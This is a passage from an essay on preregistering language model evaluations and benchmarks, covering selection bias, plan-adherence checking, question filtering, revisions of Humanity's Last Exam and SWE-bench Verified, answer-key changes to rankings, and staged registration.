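Suppose, hypothetically, that careful teams report null results in 50% of their papers and careless teams in 20%, whether or not they register. If careful teams write 80% of the registered papers and 30% of the unregistered ones, then 44% of registered papers (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20) and 29% of unregistered papers (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20) will report null results. The gap of 15 percentage points comes entirely from which teams register, because registration doesn't change how often either kind of team reports null results.

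Matching helps only if the matched papers are alike in the ways that affect selective reporting, and researchers' carefulness is hard to observe. Requiring everyone to register removes this problem because careless researchers must register too. The heart trials have this advantage, although comparing trials over time has other problems. The best test would randomly assign researchers to register or not, which none of these comparisons did.

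Hofman and colleagues expect the same difficulty in machine learning. If the people who register are those who were already careful, the people who would benefit most from registering may never do it.

### Checking whether anyone followed the plan

A plan can limit selective reporting only if researchers follow it or say where they did not. Mody and colleagues report that researchers in the animal experiments failed to disclose 21.5% of their deviations and justified only 3.4%. Researchers in the registered language model studies described earlier were more open about their deviations.

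Undisclosed deviations also make the comparisons harder to interpret. If preregistered and ordinary studies produce similar results, registration may be useless, or many of the researchers who registered a plan may not have followed it. Conway says that preregistration has not convincingly passed its own "manipulation check", psychology's term for a test of whether a treatment did to people what it was supposed to do.

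Reviewers seldom compare the plan with the paper, partly because it takes time. Several groups are trying to speed this up with language models. Repo, a researcher at the University of Turku, has built a tool that compares a registration with the finished manuscript and flags discrepancies, which the user can then refine in a chat. RegCheck is a similar tool for researchers, reviewers and editors. Mody and colleagues ask whether RegCheck was tried on the papers in the animal study, and how well it agreed with the study's own ratings. Clemens and Mahajan (2026) look into the same idea for economics in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*.

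For a tool that compares papers with their registered plans, the important figures are how many real deviations it misses and how many false ones it reports. Many false alarms would take up the reviewer time the tool was meant to save. Even a perfect tool couldn't detect earlier runs or abandoned plans, because it compares only the plan and the paper.

Plans for language model evaluations should be easier to check than most. If a psychologist registers a plan to exclude participants who "did not pay attention", a reader has to judge whether the paper followed it. For a language model evaluation, a program can compare the registered prompts, model version name, settings and scoring code with the published ones. A person would still have to decide whether any difference matters.

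### What carries over to language models

The heart trials seem the most relevant precedent for evaluations that produce many scores. A plan that names one main score in advance removes the choice among them, even if it leaves other choices open.

The economics results suggest that the detail of the plan matters more than the act of registering. An entry such as "we will compare models A and B on legal questions" would probably do little to reduce selective reporting. Evaluators can register a detailed plan more easily than economists, because they can deposit the full prompts, questions and analysis code before they start.

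The large gap for registered reports may carry over to academics, who need publications and often struggle to publish null results. It is less likely to carry over to companies, because a journal's promise to publish gives a company little reason to announce that its new model lost to a competitor's.

Horton's point about cost also limits what we can infer from medicine. A large heart trial takes years and involves hospitals and thousands of patients, so investigators can't run it in secret before they register it. Registration did not have to prevent that kind of cheating, so the difference between 57% and 8% is weak evidence of how well it would work where a secret rehearsal takes minutes. The next-model protocol is meant to prevent such rehearsals. It suits studies that use a language model as a measuring tool, but it can't be used in the same way to evaluate a particular existing model.

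Researchers who evaluate language models could run a better test than any of those above. The organiser of a shared competition or workshop could give every team access to the models through one server that logs each request, randomly require half the teams to register a plan, and compare what each team ran with what it reported. The organiser could then count selective reporting directly. In psychology and medicine, researchers have to infer it from published results, because nobody outside a study can see the analyses that were tried and dropped.

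## Where preregistration suits benchmark development and where it does not

A team that wants to know whether model A beats model B on an existing set of questions can plan almost the whole study in advance. But a team building a new set has to run drafts on models to find out whether the questions are too easy and whether the grader works, and then make changes. Benchmarks would be worse if the plan banned such changes.

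### From first draft to retirement

Most steps mix choices that have to wait for results with choices that the builders could make beforehand.

| Step | What has to respond to results | What the builders can fix first |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Very little | The skill to measure, the mix of topics, who writes and checks |
| Piloting on current models | The difficulty and the wording of the prompt | The pilot models, the size of the pilot, the scores that trigger a change |
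| Dropping easy or broken questions | Which questions go | What counts as easy or broken, and who decides |
| Fixing the grader | The rubric and parsing rules | The required agreement with human graders |
| Release | Almost nothing | The models, the settings, the main score |
| Error reports | The corrections | How people report errors and who rules on them |
| Revision | Which questions and answers change | Version numbers and the rescoring of old answers |
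| Saturation | The date of retirement | The score or error rate that leads to retirement |

Benchmark builders can state in advance what would make them drop a question, though they usually can't say which questions they will drop. The model ranking they publish at release is an ordinary comparison, so by then they have little reason to leave any part of the plan unspecified. They can register the comparison in full once the grader works and before the final run.

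### Dropping the questions that a model solves

Builders who want a hard benchmark often test each draft question on a current model and keep it only if the model fails. This biases the comparison against that model. Suppose the tax-law team writes 1,000 questions, of which model A solves 650, model B solves 600, and both solve 480.

| Questions kept | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
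| All of them | 1,000 | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Those A got wrong | 350 | 0% | 34.3% |
| Those B got wrong | 400 | 42.5% | 0% |
| Those both got wrong | 230 | 0% | 0% |

If the team filters with A, the better model comes last. Filtering with both models treats them alike but gives an advantage to any model not used as a filter. A newer model from the same company as A may share many of A's weaknesses and so lose some of that advantage.

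The scores of zero hold only if a model answers a question the same way every time. If A gets certain questions right half the time, filtering on a single try removes about half of them, and A will still solve about half of those that remain. The bias is therefore smaller in practice, but in the same direction.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, because leading models already scored over 90% on older tests such as MMLU. They filtered out questions that models at the time could solve. This was a sensible way to leave room for improvement, but it means the low scores at release were partly a product of the selection. Comparing a model used as a filter with a later model will also tend to exaggerate the progress between them.

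Although registration doesn't remove this bias, the plan can make it visible by naming the filtering models, the number of tries and the rule for dropping a question. The builders can then leave those models out of the ranking or report their scores separately.

Builders can also choose questions by a standard that doesn't require a model's answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, looked for tasks that are simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail. A person can judge all three before any model has tried the task. The builders may still know from experience where models fail, and models from several companies got both of the examples shown in the paper wrong.

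### Revisions of two well-known benchmarks

The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* had 3,000 questions. An intermediate version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, had 2,700, and the later version has 2,500. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, says that people checked questions whose answers might be searchable and removed those that were easy to find on the web. Some were replaced with questions from a backup pool.

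Scale AI used search models from OpenAI and Perplexity in this process, and other search tools might have led to different removals. A plan could have defined "easy to find" beforehand, for instance as an answer a person can find within five minutes. The builders could not then have removed questions because of their effect on a particular model's score.

HLE-Diamond is a refined version with only 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, says on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that a language model checks each answer against the key and that each question is run once. The firm now lists the original exam among its legacy tests. The smaller set gives noisier scores. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 1.0 with 2,500, though better questions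 may justify the extra noise.

SWE-bench Verified is a revision of SWE-bench, which tested models on real software problems from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench checked each repair with the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

In February 2026, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

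- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, barely above the best score at the time.

Some models could pass anyway because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details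 of the description for some problems.

The audit has its own selection problem because OpenAI chose the problems based on o3's failures. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, and this method would tend to miss tests that are too lenient, since models pass those. A registered audit could have added a random sample of solved problems.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it competes on the benchmark, and it retired the benchmark when progress had slowed. If it had promised in 2024 to repeat the audit once the best score passed, say, 75%, nobody could suspect it of choosing a convenient moment. But it published examples of the flaws that anyone can check, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

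Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows how even small revisions to a benchmark affect comparisons. Epoch AI runs only the 484 problems that it could validate on its own system. A model that solves 400 of the full 500 scores 80.0%, but on the 484 it would score between 79.3% and 82.6%, depending on how many of the missing 16 it had solved. In February 2026, Epoch AI also made major changes to the software that models use to work on the problems, so readers need to know which version produced a score.

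### How a new answer key can change a ranking

In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, a registered audit from November 2026, Lu, Zhu and Li kept models' answers fixed and changed only how they were scored. They mostly studied relation extraction, in which a program reads a document and lists facts such as who was born where. The original answer key for one dataset missed many true facts, so a model that found them lost marks. A revised key adds them.

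Lu and colleagues made 57 checks on 21 pairs of models, and the order of the pair reversed in 13. Ten of the reversals came from using a fixed confidence cutoff of 0.5 for reporting a fact, instead of each system's own method of setting the cutoff. This is "decoding" in the sense of turning confidence scores into answers, and is unrelated to a language model's temperature. The other three came from the revised key. Because the ten share one cause and often the same models, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings would be.

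On TACRED, a similar dataset, the team could compare 45 released systems, which make 990 pairs. A corrected answer key reversed the ranking in 88 pairs (8.9%), 40 of which had scores within half a percentage point of each other. Lu and colleagues prove that a reversal is impossible if the lead is larger than the two models' shifts combined. For example, if model A leads model B by five points and the new key moves each score by at most two, A stays ahead.

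They also rechecked three published claims that one system beats another. One claim reversed under the revised key, one held with a much smaller lead, and one failed on their sample even under the original key. The team had to retrain the systems because the released versions scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results. In the reversed case, the published lead was only 0.33 points, and the original winner led again, by 0.48 points, when the team retrained both systems on the revised data. The reversal appeared only when systems built for the old key were scored with the new one, so it is weak evidence of which design is better.

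A smaller experiment with three code-writing models is closer to current practice. Stricter tests lowered a pass rate from 83.5% to 76.8% on one benchmark and from 79.4% to 65.6% on another, but the same model stayed first. Switching between sampling answers and taking the most likely one changed scores by at most 1.8 points. Changing the required format for the program shifted the pass rate by as much as 84 percentage points.

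Lu and colleagues froze their plan on 3 October 2026, after much of the data already existed, and logged 147 amendments. They label the count of 13 reversals exploratory. The audit is therefore good evidence that close rankings can depend on the key, but it doesn't give a rate that readers can apply to other benchmarks.

As a precaution, benchmark builders can save every model's answers, score them with both the old and the new answer key, and publish both rankings.

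### The seven objections of 2023

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux wrote much of *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. They assume that reviewers approve the plan before the study starts, which makes registration slower than simply posting a plan. The sceptic's side produces seven objections:

1. Researchers can find an old hypothesis that fits their new result and present it as the one they set out to test.
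2. Registered work may look more trustworthy, so supervisors may steer students away from exploration.
3. Researchers need to be able to relabel a study as exploratory. Otherwise, someone whose prediction fails may hunt for datasets on which it succeeds.
4. Publication bias may grow because researchers will peek at the data and register only ideas that are likely to work.
5. People may register an idea just to claim it, which discourages others from pursuing it.
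6. P-hacking may increase because people who have publicly predicted a result want to be right.
7. Stricter checks prevent some true discoveries along with false ones. That may be a bad trade in a field where errors usually cost little and others soon correct them.

Søgaard and colleagues therefore propose limiting preregistration to research where society can tolerate little risk, such as legal or medical decision support. Reviewers could reject a paper that tests a claim in such an area without a registered plan. Ethics reviewers would help decide which topics qualify, and researchers could still publish exploratory work if they labelled it as exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues also suggest that training very large language models should perhaps require registration, because few people can repeat it.

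Van Miltenburg replied in *Resource papers as registered reports* that errors can waste substantial resources in language research too, such as the money, computing time and labelling work that go into a badly designed dataset. The paper proposes that the *Northern European Journal of Language Technology* review plans for datasets and benchmarks, and promise to publish the resulting papers if the builders follow their plans. This would also reward work that researchers tend to undervalue.

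Under this proposal, builders would run a small pilot and then submit a plan covering the purpose, contents, development process, ethics and long-term maintenance. They could make small changes later if they explained them, but larger changes might go back to the editor or reviewers. Builders could also register one stage at a time.

Van Miltenburg does not try to answer all seven objections, and concedes that much NLP research makes no prediction that could be put to a severe test. The case for preregistering a benchmark therefore rests more on getting criticism early and reducing waste than on preventing selective reporting.

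### Which objections apply to which work

The worry about exploration is justified for benchmark building. Builders rarely have a hypothesis, and requiring them to invent one would add paperwork without improving the benchmark's questions. The objection about borrowed hypotheses hardly applies to them for the same reason. Relabelling is also easy, because they can describe the whole construction phase as exploratory.

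A more serious problem is that a public plan lets researchers claim an idea early. It could also reveal test questions. Van Miltenburg suggests letting authors keep their plans under embargo. This solves both problems, but rivals won't know that someone is already building the same benchmark.

The argument that mistakes do little harm and are soon corrected is weak for a popular benchmark. SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, companies used it as a standard measure in their releases, and OpenAI published its audit 18 months later. In the meantime, a faulty test affected every comparison that included that test.

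Testing a claim on a finished benchmark raises different problems. In the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, the sceptic points out that if researchers must register before the data exist, each dataset allows only one registered study, and few NLP papers introduce new data. This is an obstacle to testing claims about models whose scores are already public. But if a language model has not yet been run on the benchmark, its answers are new data, even if the questions are old. The supporter of preregistration also argues that pressure to write new test questions would be healthy.

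A single well-run study can count against a limited claim, such as "A beats B by at least three points on these 500 questions", as clearly as it can support it. The sceptic's further argument, that negative results are harder to establish, holds only for broad claims. One success is enough to show that a technique can help, but a researcher would have to try every setting to show that it never helps.

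The objection about p-hacking may be right, but it is speculative. Søgaard and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, who would also face more paperwork if she pursued her negative result. Registration is a greater burden if reviewers have to approve every plan than if a team can post one in an afternoon. For ordinary comparisons on a finished benchmark, posting a plan without review avoids most of the seven objections.

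### Staged registration, worked through

The tax-law team could use staged registration for a new benchmark, with the floor of 20% and the ceiling of 90% from Vaccaro's example. It writes easy, ordinary and hard questions, picks a pilot model that will not appear in the final ranking, and registers these rules:

- Run the pilot model on 100 ordinary questions.
- If it gets fewer than 20 right, replace half of the ordinary questions in the final mix with easy ones.
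- If it gets more than 90 right, replace half with hard ones.
- Otherwise, keep the mix.
- After a change, run one more pilot with 100 fresh questions, then freeze the mix whatever the result.
- Never use pilot questions in the final test.

Suppose the pilot model gets 94 right. The ceiling rule applies, so the team changes the mix to half ordinary and half hard. In the second pilot, the model gets 62 right. The team then freezes the mix, registers the final comparison of A and B, and runs it on 500 new questions.

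The rule will sometimes be triggered by mistake. A model with a true accuracy of 88% has about a 23% chance of getting more than 90 of 100 questions right. The benchmark would then be somewhat harder than intended, but the team couldn't have chosen the change because it helped A.

This procedure is also fairer than dropping each question that the pilot model solves. No model has tried the final questions, so none was chosen because a particular model failed it. The new mix could still give an advantage to some models, such as those that are especially good at long calculations.

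Staging works less well for broken questions, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a question can be wrong. The team can at least ask reviewers to judge disputed questions without telling them which models answered correctly.

### Versions and hidden questions

Once a benchmark is public, its builders need a way to correct it without making old scores meaningless. Version numbers allow this if people report them. Artificial Analysis gives a version for most of the nine tests in its index and lists superseded ones separately. A version number doesn't show how much a revision changed the ranking, but builders can report that by rescoring saved answers, as Lu and colleagues did. This doesn't work for added questions, which have no saved answers.

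Keeping test questions private helps keep models from training on them. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index are private, and Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of their 544 prompts. But outsiders can't find errors in questions they can't see. OpenAI gave detailed examples of SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests, which readers can check because the problems are public. However, making the problems public had also put their solutions into training data. Benchmark developers could publish a random sample of questions at release and the rest when they retire the benchmark.

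A hidden test also wears out as people use it, because each score gives developers a little information that they can use to tune their systems. Vaccaro mentions work on this problem by Dwork and colleagues (2015), who proposed a "reusable holdout". A server keeps two random sets of questions, one public and one hidden, and handles each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the score on both sets.
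2. If the two scores are close, say within three points, it returns only the public score. The developer learns almost nothing about the hidden questions.
3. If they are further apart, it returns the hidden score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the server stops answering.

The server would return 78% for a system that scored 78% on the public set and 77% on the hidden set. If the developer then tuned the system to 85% on the public set while its hidden score stayed at 77%, the server would return roughly 77%. The method also adds noise to the cutoff so that developers can't work out the hidden score from which reply they get.

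The method lets a developer try many configurations without gradually fitting them to the hidden questions. But its noise makes it poorly suited to separating two models that are one point apart, and its mathematical guarantees are useful only with far more than a few hundred questions. It also doesn't stop a company from submitting ten models and announcing the best score, so a registered plan would still have to say which submission counts.

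### Plans that nobody can finish in advance

MSR's "continuity acceptance" is for studies in which later analyses, such as follow-up checks to find out why an automated approach failed, depend on what happens earlier.

Authors in this category get the reviewers' comments and may present their plan at the conference, but they can't proceed to the second stage of review. If they later submit the finished study to the partner journal, the journal treats it as a new submission and reviews it independently of the earlier plan.

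A benchmark team would benefit from this early criticism, particularly if a reviewer noticed a faulty grader before the team had written thousands of questions. But the category does little to prevent selective reporting, because the journal can still reject a paper because its results are dull. Van Miltenburg's proposal would suit most benchmarks better, since it promises publication and allows reasonable changes. MSR can also give exploratory studies an in-principle acceptance if the authors describe the planned analysis in depth, so a team with good rules for its pilots might not need the weaker category.

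### New models during the study

A team can write a staged plan for its questions, but it doesn't control when companies release models. Thomas and colleagues found that the wait for the next model is usually short. Most benchmarks take much longer to build, so a team that registers a comparison of two models may find that readers have lost interest in both by the time it finishes.

Vaccaro's rule that researchers list all their models in advance doesn't cover important models that are released partway through a study. A team that adds new models freely could include only those that support its claims, but a team that adds none will publish a paper that is already out of date.

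The plan can instead include a rule for new models. For example, the team might commit to testing the most expensive general-purpose model available on 1 March from each of four named companies, and to reporting all four results. An outsider can then check whether the team followed the rule. The team can put models released after that date in a separate table, using the same prompt and settings, so that readers know it had already seen other results. A team can go further and register a test for a model that doesn't exist yet, but this suits claims about models in general better than a ranking of those on the market.

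The questions may also prove too easy for a new model. Suppose the pilot model scored 62% and a model released the week before publication scores 95%. Replacing the questions that the new model solved would bias the ranking against it, as in the example of filtering with A. It would be better to publish the result as it stands and start a harder version with new questions.

The judge may also change during a study. If the provider withdraws the registered version, a team that has saved the answers and grades can regrade a random sample with the replacement and report how often the grades differ.
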